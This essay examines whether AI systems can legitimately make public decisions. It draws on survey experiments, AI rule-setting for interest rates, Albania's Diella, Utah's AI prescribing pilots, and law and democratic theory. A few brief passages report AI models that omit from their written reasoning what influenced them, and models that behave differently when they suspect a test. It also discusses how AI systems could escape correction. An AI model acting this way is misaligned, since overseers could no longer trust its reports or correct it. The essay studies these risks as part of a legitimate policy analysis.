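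To test how people would react, they surveyed 1,201 Britons on an online panel, sampled to resemble the population by sex, age and political affiliation. They kept 1,198 after excluding three who had failed both attention checks. Each respondent read three descriptions of government work, which covered taxes, welfare benefits and assessing defendants for bail. Each description had five versions, and respondents got one at random. In one version, human officials did the work. In another, AI did it and brought practical benefits. The other three described the same benefits, and each added a paragraph about one of the three tensions.

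After each description, respondents answered two questions about trust, on whether the government acts in citizens' best interests and whether it makes quick and good decisions. They also answered two about control, on whether "we" are losing control over important government decisions and whether anonymous forces make decisions that affect their lives. The table gives the average answers.

| What respondents read | Trust in government | Sense of lost control (1–7) |
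|---|---|---|
| **Officials do the work** | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| **AI does it, with benefits** | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| **Benefits and dependency** | Lower than with officials | 5.43 |
| **Benefits and weak contestability** | Lower than with officials | 5.36 |
| **Benefits and weak assessability** | Lower than with officials | 5.43 |

When people were told only about the benefits, trust rose by half a point, but the sense of lost control also rose, by 0.36 points. Both effects appeared in all three areas of government. So people can believe that AI improves their government and also feel they have less control over it. In Scharpf's terms, perceived output legitimacy rose and perceived input legitimacy fell, although the questions don't match his terms exactly.

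Reading about any one of the three risks reversed the gain in trust, even though respondents had also read about the benefits. Their sense of lost control was about 1.3 points higher than with human officials. Reading about AI and its benefits accounted for a little over a quarter of that difference, and the added paragraph about a risk accounted for the rest. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

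Among respondents who read about human officials, 45% wanted the state to use more AI, compared with 23% of those who read about AI and its benefits. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that fewer people in the second group wanted more AI largely because they had just read about a state that already used it, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the description put them off.

Some of these results are less surprising than they look. One of the trust questions is about quick decisions, and the researchers had just told respondents that AI speeds up the work. People also tend to react badly to bad news. The three risks are quite different but had almost the same effect, so respondents may have been reacting partly to being warned at all by an apparently reliable source. But in a trial run with 301 people, respondents understood the particular risks. Those who read about dependency, for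 example, agreed much more strongly that the government could no longer function without AI.

The comparison is also uneven. No participants read a paragraph about the faults of human officials, whose decisions can be hard to understand and expensive to appeal. Such a warning might have reduced trust in them as well. Participants also didn't read about an AI system that explained its decisions, allowed effective appeals and had trained staff ready to replace it. The experiment shows that people dislike losing control over AI, but not how much of their trust such safeguards would restore.

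### After years with a working system

Experiments based on short descriptions isolate causes well, because the researcher can change one paragraph and keep everything else the same. They are much less informative about "failure by success", which is a prediction about how opinions change over the years. Wuttke and colleagues told participants about problems that might become visible later. This is a reasonable substitute for tracking opinions over time only if people who gradually discover a problem react like people who read about it in half a minute.

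Citizens may not accept good results in place of a say. Someone whose tax refund arrives in two days every year may stop thinking about who calculated it, and may not mind when a newspaper reports that nobody fully understands the system. Or she may be content for a decade, until the system wrongly stops her benefits and she can't find anyone with the power to correct it. The measured loss of control would be too large in the first case and too small in the second.

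A description also gives people the result as a fact, whereas in real life they have to find out about it. Engel notes that the public often doesn't notice good or bad government. Trust in the European Central Bank fell furthest while inflation was at or below the bank's target. People could likewise give an AI system no credit for performing very well on its own measure, or blame it for a recession.

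People's familiarity with AI has changed too. Both German experiments took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so few respondents would have used a system that could answer questions in ordinary language. Experience with such systems might make people more trusting of them, or more aware of their mistakes.

A better test could be modelled on Olken's experiment. A country could introduce the same AI system for housing benefit in fifty towns and choose at random which of them also get a vote on its priorities, a human appeals office or a published error rate. Researchers would then survey residents every year. They would need to look separately at people whose claims the system had refused, because a government most needs their acceptance and is least likely to get it from good average results.

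## Can an AI system be given a mandate as a central bank is?

A town that let an AI system decide housing benefit claims would first have to settle questions such as what the system should aim for, who may overrule it and how to stop using it. Legislatures settle the same questions for central banks. Besides good results, a legitimate delegation needs authorisation, a bounded goal, a measurable result, reasons, contestability and reversibility. Monetary policy is a good test of whether an AI system could meet these six conditions, because its goal can be stated as one number and economists have discussed automating it for decades.

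### From Friedman's computer to learned rules

Milton Friedman, who wanted the money supply to grow at a fixed rate, liked to say that he would replace the Federal Reserve with a computer. The computer would have kept to that rate regardless of persuasion or pressure, even when the economy changed and a different rate was needed.

In 1993 the economist John Taylor published a rule that does respond to the economy. It sets the interest rate at

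i = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y

Here π is inflation in per cent and y is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. If inflation is 4% and output is 1% below normal, the rate is 2 + 4 + 1 − 0.5 = 6.5%. Anybody can check the sum, but there is no reason to think 0.5 is the best value for either coefficient.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns to choose those that earn the most reward, can search for a better rule for setting interest rates. Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal Monetary Policy Using Reinforcement Learning*, used American data from 1987 to 2007 to model how inflation and output respond to interest rates. Their program then set rates in this simulated economy and lost reward whenever inflation or output strayed from its target. The resulting rules outperformed both Taylor's rule and the rates the Federal Reserve had actually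 set. In the most flexible version of the model, they reduced the central bank's loss by more than 43%.

This comparison is unfair to the Federal Reserve, which had to make each decision without knowing the next twenty years of data. It also assumes that people would have behaved the same way under a different policy. Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that they wouldn't, because firms and workers adjust their expectations when a central bank changes its rule. The data also end just before the 2008 financial crisis, when a good rule would have mattered most.

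Other researchers have used AI to simulate a rate-setting committee instead of replacing it. For *FOMC In Silico* (2025), Kazinnik and Sinclair gave AI agents the profiles of real members of the Federal Reserve's committee and had them debate the decision of July 2025. The agents disagreed more when the researchers added political pressure. Such a simulation may help predict a committee's decisions, but an AI that imitates central bankers well will also imitate their mistakes.

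Central banks use AI mainly to prepare decisions. Economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) forecast inflation with machine learning, and the Bundesbank uses a language model to grade how strict the ECB's statements sound. Michele Bullock, the governor of Australia's central bank, said in September 2025 that the bank was not using AI to set monetary policy. No major central bank has announced since then that it would hand these decisions over to AI.

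### Which model would parliament authorise?

A parliament could pass a law giving an AI system the power to set interest rates, just as it can give that power to a committee. The Bank of England is a public body whose only powers come from the law. With an AI system, it would be harder to say exactly what the parliament was authorising, because the most capable models belong to private companies, which trained them for many purposes and decided how they should behave.

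*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) examines one way of making those decisions. The AI company Anthropic writes a list of principles, which it calls a constitution, and trains its model to follow them. Gilad Abiri, a law professor, thinks the principles make the system easier to discuss in public, but he objects that a company which writes them alone asks everyone to trust it with political choices. He proposes that citizens draft the constitution through public hearings and assemblies, and that all leading models used in a country be required to follow it. He calls this a thought experiment, partly because it assumes the training method does what its developers claim.

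A central bank could avoid much of this problem by training a small model of its own, as Hinterlang and Tänzer did. But a small model whose only inputs are a few statistics can't assess whether a war will keep oil prices high. For that, the bank would want a general model, and the bank would then depend on the choices of the company that trained the model.

Abiri also argues that AI lacks the roots in a particular community that help give human decision-makers authority. This objection is weaker for monetary policy, because central bankers are hardly typical of the community either, and both they and the AI would get their goal from parliament.

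A more practical difficulty is that companies update their models. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same test to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 released three months apart. Accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, although the product's name stayed the same. Central banks also change when a new governor arrives, but the appointment is public and legislators can question the candidate. A law could treat each new version of a model as a new appointment that requires tests and a vote. Until the new version was approved, the bank would need its own copy of the old one, because the company could otherwise withdraw it.

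### Writing down the trade-off

AI does better than a committee on the second condition, a bounded goal, because a program trained by reinforcement learning needs a number for every trade-off. A committee can promise to bring inflation down "at an appropriate pace" without saying how fast that is.

Suppose the program has to minimise the loss

L = (π − 2)² + wu²

where u is how many percentage points unemployment is above normal, and w is how much weight unemployment gets. Inflation is 5%, and the program can choose between two policies. A fast one brings inflation down to 2% within a year but raises unemployment to 3 points above normal, for a loss of 9w. A slow one leaves inflation at 4% and unemployment at 1 point above normal, for a loss of 4 + w. If w is 1, the slow policy is better, by 5 to 9. If w is 0.25, the fast one is better, by 2.25 to 4.25.

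So the choice between the two policies depends entirely on w, a value judgement that parliament could vote on. Such a vote would make monetary policy more like NICE's decisions about medicines, where people can object to a specific threshold. It would also answer part of van 't Klooster's complaint that central banks settle political questions while claiming only to choose the means.

However, the program would not account for anything that legislators forgot to include. If house prices aren't in the formula, it would not respond to any boom in house prices as long as inflation and unemployment stayed on target. A general language model could take such things into account without a formula, but its weight on unemployment would be hidden again, as it is in a committee.

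### Why inflation is easy to check

It is unusually easy to tell whether a central bank has met its inflation target, because the target is one number, fixed in advance, and a statistical office independent of the bank measures inflation every month. The effects of a decision mostly appear within two or three years, and shoppers would notice if the official figures were badly wrong.

Few public goals are like a central bank's. When a court decides which parent a child should live with, the result may take fifteen years to appear, nobody can observe how the child would have fared with the other parent, and people disagree about what a good childhood is. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that there is no established science for choosing which goal to optimise for a society. It adds that a single goal grossly oversimplifies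 social life, and that qualities such as trust and friendship may get lost because they are hard to measure.

Human judges face the same problem, and we let them decide anyway. Their authority rests on things such as their training, the law they apply and the possibility of appeal, rather than on a measured record of good results. An AI system whose main credential is that it decides better needs a goal against which someone can show that it does.

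Even for interest rates, evidence of an AI system's reliability would build up slowly. The Federal Reserve normally makes eight decisions a year, or 80 in a decade. A system that made a serious mistake in 3.7% of its decisions, or about one every three and a half years, would still have roughly a one in twenty chance of getting through a decade without any. As a rule of thumb, if a system makes no serious mistakes in n independent cases, we can be about 95% confident only that its error rate is below 3/n. Interest-rate decisions are not even independent, since one misunderstanding of the economy can lead to several bad decisions in a row.

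Human committees have equally short records. AI has an advantage because researchers can test it on thousands of simulated crises, which would take a committee several lifetimes. But replaying 2008 doesn't test a model's forecasting if its training data describes that year's crash. Recent models also sometimes flag a scenario as a possible test, and a model that treats a scenario as a test may behave differently in use.

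### Full records and doubtful reasons

A central bank could store everything its AI system had received and produced. It could then rerun a decision with one figure changed to see, for example, whether the system would still have raised the rate if unemployment had been one percentage point higher. Nobody can rerun a committee's decision in this way. The Federal Reserve publishes full transcripts of its meetings, but only after five years, and members may have settled their views before the meeting began.

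With a simple rule such as Taylor's, the formula is the reason for the decision. A language model writes an explanation, which may leave out what influenced it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a study by Anthropic, added hints about the answer to test questions. When the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Abiri's proposal doesn't solve this problem. He concedes that making a system's principles public explains the system in general but doesn't make its individual decisions any clearer.

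A central banker can also hide her reasons, for example by citing risks to growth when she wants to help the governing party. But her colleagues can contradict her, vote against her and publish their dissent, and a parliamentary committee can question each of them separately. Nine copies of one AI model would be a poor substitute for nine central bankers because they would tend to make the same errors.

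An AI system has no career, so a president can't offer it another term or threaten its next job. This is an advantage over a human chair such as Arthur Burns, whom Nixon pressed for lower rates. But Tucker relies on officials' desire for esteem to keep them faithful to the mandate, and a model's training would have to keep it faithful instead. A president who wanted lower rates before an election might also turn to pressuring the people who maintain the model, such as the engineer who sets w, whom few voters have heard of.

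### Nobody to dismiss

Monetary policy decisions would be no harder to contest if an AI system made them instead of a committee, because nobody can appeal against them now. AI could make decisions about individuals, such as those on benefit claims, harder to contest if the office that hears appeals uses the same model.

The difference is larger when something goes wrong. Parliament can summon a governor, make her explain herself and, for good cause, dismiss her, and that prospect gives her a reason to be careful. Switching off an AI system imposes no comparable penalty on anyone. The central bank may blame the company that built the system, and the company may reply that the bank gave the system the wrong goal. A law could require one named official to answer for the system's decisions, but she would need the power to overrule it, or she would be blamed for decisions she couldn't change.

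The power to overrule the AI raises Majone's problem again, since overruling an agency should be neither too easy nor too hard. One compromise, modelled on the rules for overruling the German Cartel Office, would let the AI set the rate and allow a human committee to overrule it only in public and with written reasons. Over time, economists could compare the AI's choices with the committee's corrections, although they could not observe the effects the rejected rates would have had.

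Reversibility also requires people who can still set interest rates without the system. A bank could keep a staff for this at first, but it might not keep one for decades.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania made the best-known attempt to give an AI system public office. In January 2025 a chatbot called Diella began helping people use the government's online services. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would join his cabinet. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), it was to oversee public tenders and assess every bid independently, and Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption".

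Legally, two presidential decrees that month only gave the prime minister responsibility for setting up and running a virtual minister. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the decrees, arguing that the president had created a ministry the constitution doesn't provide for. The Constitutional Court rejected the challenge on 8 October 2026. JavaNews.al's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026) reported that the judges described Diella as an AI platform, not an official or a constitutional body. They held that the decrees concerned only the prime minister's own duties and contained no general rules that the Court could review, and that these members had no standing to bring the dispute over powers. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether an AI system could be a minister.

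Diella does not seem to have decided any tenders. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, quotes the IT expert Besmir Semanaj, who saw no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. In August 2026 the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

By then, prosecutors were investigating the National Agency for the Information Society, which built Diella and runs Albania's digital government. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that the director and deputy director face charges and that courts have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Nobody had been indicted at that point, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders.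 But the case shows why it matters who controls a model, since officials who could rig a tender might also be able to change the instructions of the system that judges it.

Rama's description of the plan has kept changing. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that the answer was better intelligence in the hands of those who bear responsibility, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Qëndrimi për IA në OKB, Rama*. On 10 November, *IA do të jetë ndryshim loje* (Aleksi, 2026) reported from Paris that he was aiming for public procurement done entirely with AI. A week later he presented a new central purchasing system in Tirana. The government's Media and Information Agency, in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, summarised his message as technology supporting every step while humans still make the decisions. In the same speech, Rama said Diella would supervise the technical specifications,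 the price limits and the evaluation of bids. If an official signs whatever evaluation Diella has supervised, it is hard to say who made the decision.

The speech also shows how hard it is to measure success at preventing corruption. Rama said that contracts awarded without competition had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the previous year. Only 23% of Albanian contracts attracted a single bid in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. These are real signs of openness, achieved without Diella. But a tender can attract several bids and still be corrupt. Prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened in 2025 to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. Successful corruption doesn't show up in the statistics, whereas inflation can't be hidden this way because people see prices every day.

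### Prescriptions without a doctor's visit

Utah delegated less than Albania had announced, but the AI there really makes decisions. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from a company called Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. The system may choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, and the service starts at $4.99 a month. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of supervision:

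- A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
- From then on, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

The rule of thumb used for interest rates also applies to these thresholds. If none of the first 100 patients gets a seriously wrong prescription, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, and if none of the first 500 does, it could still be as high as 0.6%. That may well be good enough for acne creams, which rarely do lasting harm. For a drug that can kill, Utah might want to know that serious errors occur in fewer than one case in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 patients without a serious error to show.

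An earlier pilot also reduced human review in stages. Since January 2026, a system from Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and that about 10% would be checked at random after that. Counting each class separately makes sense, because a system that handles blood pressure pills well may still make mistakes with insulin.

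Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot in April 2026, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), calling the pilot a controlled test of safety and pointing out that a physician was still reviewing every refill. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported that by October the state had added three more pilots, for acne, refills and pelvic floor therapy. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that outsiders would evaluate these pilots, which should make the results more believable than if the companies evaluated themselves.

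The legal basis is a contract. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla relieves the company of certain rules for twelve months, under a state law that allows such experiments. It states that this relief is not an endorsement. Patients who suffer physical harm keep any legal remedy that the agreement doesn't expressly waive.

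The table applies the six conditions to both cases.

| Condition | Diella | Utah's acne pilot |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorisation** | Decrees make the prime minister responsible, but no law gives Diella a power to decide | A state law lets officials waive rules for a trial |
| **Bounded goal** | Tenders without corruption, with no published task in detail | A short list of treatments for one condition |
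| **Measurable result** | Poor, since successful corruption stays hidden | Good for common errors, weak for rare ones |
| **Reasons given** | The government promises that outsiders can audit decisions | A physician can judge a prescription from the patient's records |
| **Contestability** | Bidders can appeal, if nobody threatens them | Patients can see a doctor instead, and can still sue over some harms |
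| **Reversibility** | Easy so far, since officials still make the decisions | The agreement ends after twelve months unless the state extends it |

Utah's pilot does better on most of them, largely because it is narrow. Its patients also choose to take part, unlike companies bidding for public contracts or borrowers facing higher interest rates. However, politicians in both places play down what the machine decides. In the state's news release, Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored Utah's law, praised the Doctronic pilot for the principle of "doctor, not device," but once a pilot reaches its last stage, no doctor will see most of the prescriptions.

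### What the law allows

American law probably permits a good deal of delegation to AI. *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) reviews the main objections. Congress may delegate a decision if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and an algorithm needs a more precise goal than most laws provide. Courts worry about handing public power to private parties because those parties have their own interests, but an algorithm has none. In due process cases, courts weigh what a person stands to lose against the risk of error and the cost of a better procedure, so a more accurate system might pass more easily than an official. Coglianese and Lehr expected people to keep choosing the goals and overseeing the systems.

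In a later article, which Abiri quotes, they grant that black-box algorithms seem "at first glance" to conflict with an agency's duty to give reasons. But they think an agency can usually meet this duty by explaining what the algorithm is meant to achieve, what data it uses and how well it performed in tests, without tracing every step of a calculation.

These arguments suit the systems of 2017, which an agency trained for one task with one stated goal. They fit general models less well. Congress didn't write the principles that guide a company's model, and the company does have interests of its own. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the Federal Communications Commission to rely on a private company's calculations for a telephone subsidy, largely because the commission kept the final decision. An agency that merely adopted a private model's answers would have a weaker legal case. *Trump v.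 Slaughter* may add an obstacle, since a model that the president couldn't replace would put executive power outside his control.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor in Chicago, considers four possible grounds for such a right. Human decisions might be more accurate, let people take part and hear reasons, treat them more as individuals, or spare others from harm. He finds that none of these justifies a general right, because human officials often do badly on the same tests. He would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would cover concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination. This is persuasive for decisions such as predicting whether a defendant will miss a court date, because people can check the predictions. It offers much less to a parent in a custody case, because nobody knows what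 a well-calibrated answer would be.

The European Union starts from the opposite presumption. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, so a parliament can still allow benefit claims to be decided automatically. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The rule may therefore still apply when an official approves whatever the computer suggests.

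The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that decide who gets public benefits. Public bodies must have trained people oversee these systems, and those affected can ask for an explanation. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone most of them until December 2027.

Both laws mainly protect individuals, so they would hardly affect the use of AI in procurement or monetary policy. A company that loses a public contract is not a person under the data protection rules, and the AI Act's high-risk list doesn't include procurement or monetary policy. The European Central Bank's statute requires the bank's Governing Council to formulate monetary policy, so handing that task to an AI system would require a treaty change. But the council could vote every six weeks for whatever rate the system recommended without breaking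 the rules on automated decisions.

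## Does the case for participation weaken as AI decisions become reliably better?

If a central bank's council always votes for the interest rate an AI system recommends, the council has only formal power. People might welcome this if the recommendations were excellent. We will therefore assume that the system decides better than the council, a parliament or a referendum would, judged by goals the public chose, although the earlier sections left this in doubt.

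Better AI could weaken the case for participation, because people take part in decisions partly to improve them, and that reason fades once their involvement no longer helps. But good results could also become a worse substitute for participation. Voters tolerate an interest rate they had no say in because their representatives set the central bank's goal, can check whether the bank met it and can take back the power to set rates. If a more capable AI system is harder to check or replace, its results make up less for the lack of a say, however good they are.

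Both could happen at once, which would leave less reason to involve people in each decision and less reason for them to accept decisions made without them.

### Which reasons depend on accuracy

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) groups the usual justifications of democracy into three: it legitimates power, it treats people as equals and protects them from domination, and it improves decisions by drawing on what many people know. Only the third depends directly on how well people decide compared with AI. The table sorts more specific reasons for participation by how greater AI accuracy affects them.

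| Reason for participation | As AI becomes more accurate | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Correcting mistakes** | Shrinks | There are fewer mistakes, and people who step in are more often wrong |
| **Supplying knowledge** | Mostly shrinks | The system already has most of the facts, though not always what people would give up for what |
| **Equal standing** | Stays | Christiano and Kolodny object to who decides, not to how well |
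| **Non-domination** | Stays | People still depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the system |
| **Guarding against rare, irreversible failure** | May grow | People rely on the system more and keep fewer means of stepping in |

Participation can also supply knowledge, and this is the reason for it that is hardest to assess as AI improves. Pournaras and colleagues argue that when people deliberate, they come up with solutions beyond those that generative AI offers alone. This is an empirical claim that a better system could prove wrong. But if residents work out what they want only by arguing about it, even a better system can't find out what they want beforehand.

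The case for participation can be outweighed even if its importance stays the same, because keeping an elected council for the sake of equality means accepting more mistakes as AI systems improve. If an AI system would get one more decision right in every hundred than the council, keeping the council means one extra mistake per hundred decisions. If the system would get nineteen more right, keeping the council means nineteen extra mistakes.

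### What a rare failure does to the sum

An example with invented numbers shows why guarding against failure is different. Suppose people decide correctly 80% of the time and each wrong decision does 100 units of harm, so their mistakes do an average of 20 units of harm per decision. An AI system that is right 90% of the time reduces that average by 10 units, and one that is right 99% of the time reduces it by 19. No system can reduce it by more than 20, because at that point no mistakes remain.

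The comparison also depends on failures that nobody notices in time. A system might allocate hospital beds well for years while someone who has tampered with it favours certain patients, or while its goal slowly drifts from what the public wanted. By the time people find out, the staff who could have taken over are gone. If such a failure does 2,500 units more harm than an ordinary mistake and has a 1% chance of occurring per decision, the expected extra harm is 25 units, more than any gain in accuracy can offset. At 0.5% it is 12.5 units, and the 99% accurate system is the better choice.

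| Chance of undetected failure | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 99% of the time | AI never makes an ordinary mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | +10 | +19 | +20 |
| **0.1%** | +7.5 | +16.5 | +17.5 |
| **0.5%** | −2.5 | +6.5 | +7.5 |
| **1%** | −15 | −6 | −5 |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 100% adds only 1, while halving the chance of failure from 1% to 0.5% adds 12.5. So once a system is very accurate, making it safer is worth much more than making it more accurate.

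The table assumes that accuracy and the chance of failure are unrelated, and a defender of delegation should challenge that assumption. Suppose that undetected failures start as ordinary mistakes, and that one in ten mistakes leads to an undetected failure. The 90% system then fails in 1% of decisions and loses by 15, but the 99% system fails in only 0.1% and wins by 16.5. Greater accuracy would then remove most of the danger too. This is plausible for a misread X-ray but much less plausible for tampering or for a badly specified goal, because a system can score 99% when measured against the wrong goal.

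A government can also delegate decisions while keeping the ability to step in. Suppose it spends 3 per decision on keeping trained staff, full records and the legal power to intervene, and that this always stops a failure in time. With a 1% chance of failure, the 99% system now gains 16 instead of losing 6. But if the chance is only one in 10,000, the expected loss without these safeguards is 0.25, so someone who cares only about results would let the staff go rather than spend 3 to avoid it.

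To do this responsibly, a government would have to know the chance is that low. Counting past failures isn't enough to establish this, because unnoticed failures aren't counted.

So even an instrumentalist such as Arneson has a reason to keep people involved that doesn't weaken as accuracy rises. The reason is narrower than democrats might like, because it supports a competent emergency staff more directly than a vote for everyone. Wider participation helps mainly because people harmed by a failure often notice it first, and because an emergency staff that is accountable to no one can also fail.

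### Decisions that nobody can follow

John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, argues that good results can lead a society into this position without anyone choosing it. By algocracy he means a system of government in which algorithms limit how people can take part in public decisions and understand them. Computers don't have to seize power for this to happen. His argument is short:

1. A legitimate way of making decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
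2. The more a government relies on algorithms, the less people can do either.
3. So growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy.

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse. People used to shelve books with books and kitchenware with kitchenware, so anyone could find things. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is space, which wastes less room and speeds up orders. Workers know why the company does this, but they can't find anything unless the software directs them. Danaher thinks a government could similarly adopt a simple system for public decisions because it is faster and more accurate, then build others on top of it until nobody can understand the whole.

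He thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure, and he grants that an algorithm can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss. He takes seriously Tal Zarsky's argument that automation could protect minorities from officials' hidden biases, although programmers can build in their own. For these reasons, he doubts that people should simply resist such systems.

But Danaher also doubts that people can keep the benefits of algorithmic decisions while staying involved in making them. Human review achieves little if the system is too complex to understand. If the law allowed only systems that people can understand, few citizens would have the training to check them, so specialists would do it, and rule by experts would replace rule by algorithms. Danaher also doubts that giving everyone a personal AI assistant would solve the problem. His evidence comes from chess, where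 teams of people and computers were for a time the strongest players. The best teams did not include the best human players, who were too inclined to second-guess the computer. In a partnership that works well, the person may therefore mostly defer to the computer.

The premise about understanding is the weakest part of the argument because it would also count against expert bodies such as central banks. Danaher says people must be able to examine the factors a system uses, not just know roughly what it is for, and that an explanation only trained specialists can follow isn't enough. Hardly any voter could examine a central bank's forecasting model that closely. Danaher accepts that governments already rely on experts whom the public can't follow, but calls this a compromise that we should overcome if we can. A less demanding standard would require only that competent people independent of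 the agency can test its reasons and tell the public what they find. Central banks can meet that standard, but an AI system that no outsider can understand would not.

*The Root of Algocratic Illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads rulers to violate the public's rights or their own duties. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties, so the standards for human rulers apply to them with less force. This is a fair correction, but the people who use the algorithms still have duties. A minister who stops someone's benefits owes that person a reason, whether a clerk or a program worked out the decision. If the program makes it impossible to give one, the minister has still failed in a duty.

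### Better judgement and the right to use it

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that accuracy can't make an automated system's power legitimate. They give the example of a friend who keeps losing money on risky investments. If you care about her and are excellent with money, you would make better decisions about her savings than she does, but this doesn't entitle you to make them. Stone and Mittelstadt separate the question of who may hold power from the questions of how that person should use it and for what ends. Accuracy, efficiency and expertise concern how someone uses power, so improving them doesn't settle who should have it.

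They accept that good ends can justify using power that nobody had a right to. The apartheid government of South Africa was illegitimate, but it was better for it to enforce the law against murder than not to. On this view, an unauthorised AI system that saves many lives might be worth obeying for now, even though its operators would have no right to be in charge.

The example of the friend is persuasive partly because the money is hers. Suppose instead that she manages her children's inheritance and is about to lose it. Your skill now matters more, and a court might well take control of the money away from her. But your investment record wouldn't entitle you to appoint yourself trustee. The court would have to appoint you, and you would have to account to it. An instrumentalist can reply that this rule exists because self-appointed trustees tend to do harm, which again explains the rule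 by its results. The example doesn't refute that reply, but it does suggest that even where other people's interests are at stake, someone other than the expert should decide whether the expert takes over.

For most powerful systems, Stone and Mittelstadt think this authority should come from democratic decisions in which everyone has equal influence. Consent rarely works, because people often don't know that a system is evaluating them or can't go elsewhere. A defendant, for example, can't choose a court that doesn't use risk scores. Stone and Mittelstadt concede that no democracy achieves fully equal influence, and they treat legitimacy as a matter of degree.

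This doesn't require a vote on every decision. A parliament authorises insurance companies and sets limits on what they may do, but it doesn't set each customer's premium. It could likewise authorise an AI system and leave the technical choices to experts. The case for participation in setting the terms doesn't weaken as AI improves, because it never depended on voters being more accurate than AI. Stone and Mittelstadt hardly argue for participation in each decision.

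They also argue that a new system may need new authorisation even where the old power was legitimate. When American courts began to use COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, the company gained some of the influence over pretrial detention. Voters had authorised judges to make these decisions, but had not authorised Northpointe. If a government replaced its AI system with a more accurate one from another supplier, it would again face the question of whether the supplier's influence was authorised.

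Stone and Mittelstadt first answer that if democratic control makes decisions less accurate, this is "simply the cost we must pay for legitimate power". They consider this answer sound in theory but look for an arrangement that sacrifices less accuracy, which is why they leave technical matters to experts. They don't say how much accuracy people should be willing to give up. A parliament that refuses a system which would prevent a thousand deaths a year needs a better justification than that accuracy is a separate question from legitimacy.

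### A state that doesn't need its citizens

Stone and Mittelstadt assume that people can still authorise and restrain the system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) questions whether that would last. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, and it has to worry about strikes and unrest. This dependence reinforces citizens' formal rights. If AI does most of the work and supplies most of the revenue, and machines do the policing and fighting, a government would have much less to lose by ignoring its citizens.

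A government that earns most of its money from oil has less reason to bargain with taxpayers. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies this comparison to AI and proposes that governments tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after people. The tax would be a strange remedy on its own, because a state that lives on it no longer depends on its citizens' wages either. The argument for acting early is stronger, because while governments still need voters, voters can insist on rules about who receives the money.

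The same paper claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi citizens have had subsidised fuel, free health care and many public jobs, with very little say over who governs. An oil state can therefore deliver good results for decades without participation. Kulveit and colleagues allow for something similar when they distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but may live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure their basic needs. The Saudi case can't show how people would fare if the government later decided to spend its oil money differently.

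Norway gives more reason for optimism. It has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. But its democracy was well established before the oil income began, and the government still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes. Norway's experience suggests that strong institutions can survive when the state has a large income that doesn't depend on citizens, but it doesn't show whether they could survive if the state didn't need its citizens at all.

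If a government has served people well for thirty years partly because it needed them, that record is weak evidence of how it will treat them when it doesn't. A reliably good AI system may keep serving people without that pressure if its goals never change. But somebody has to be able to correct or update those goals, and citizens without leverage can't do much to influence who that is.

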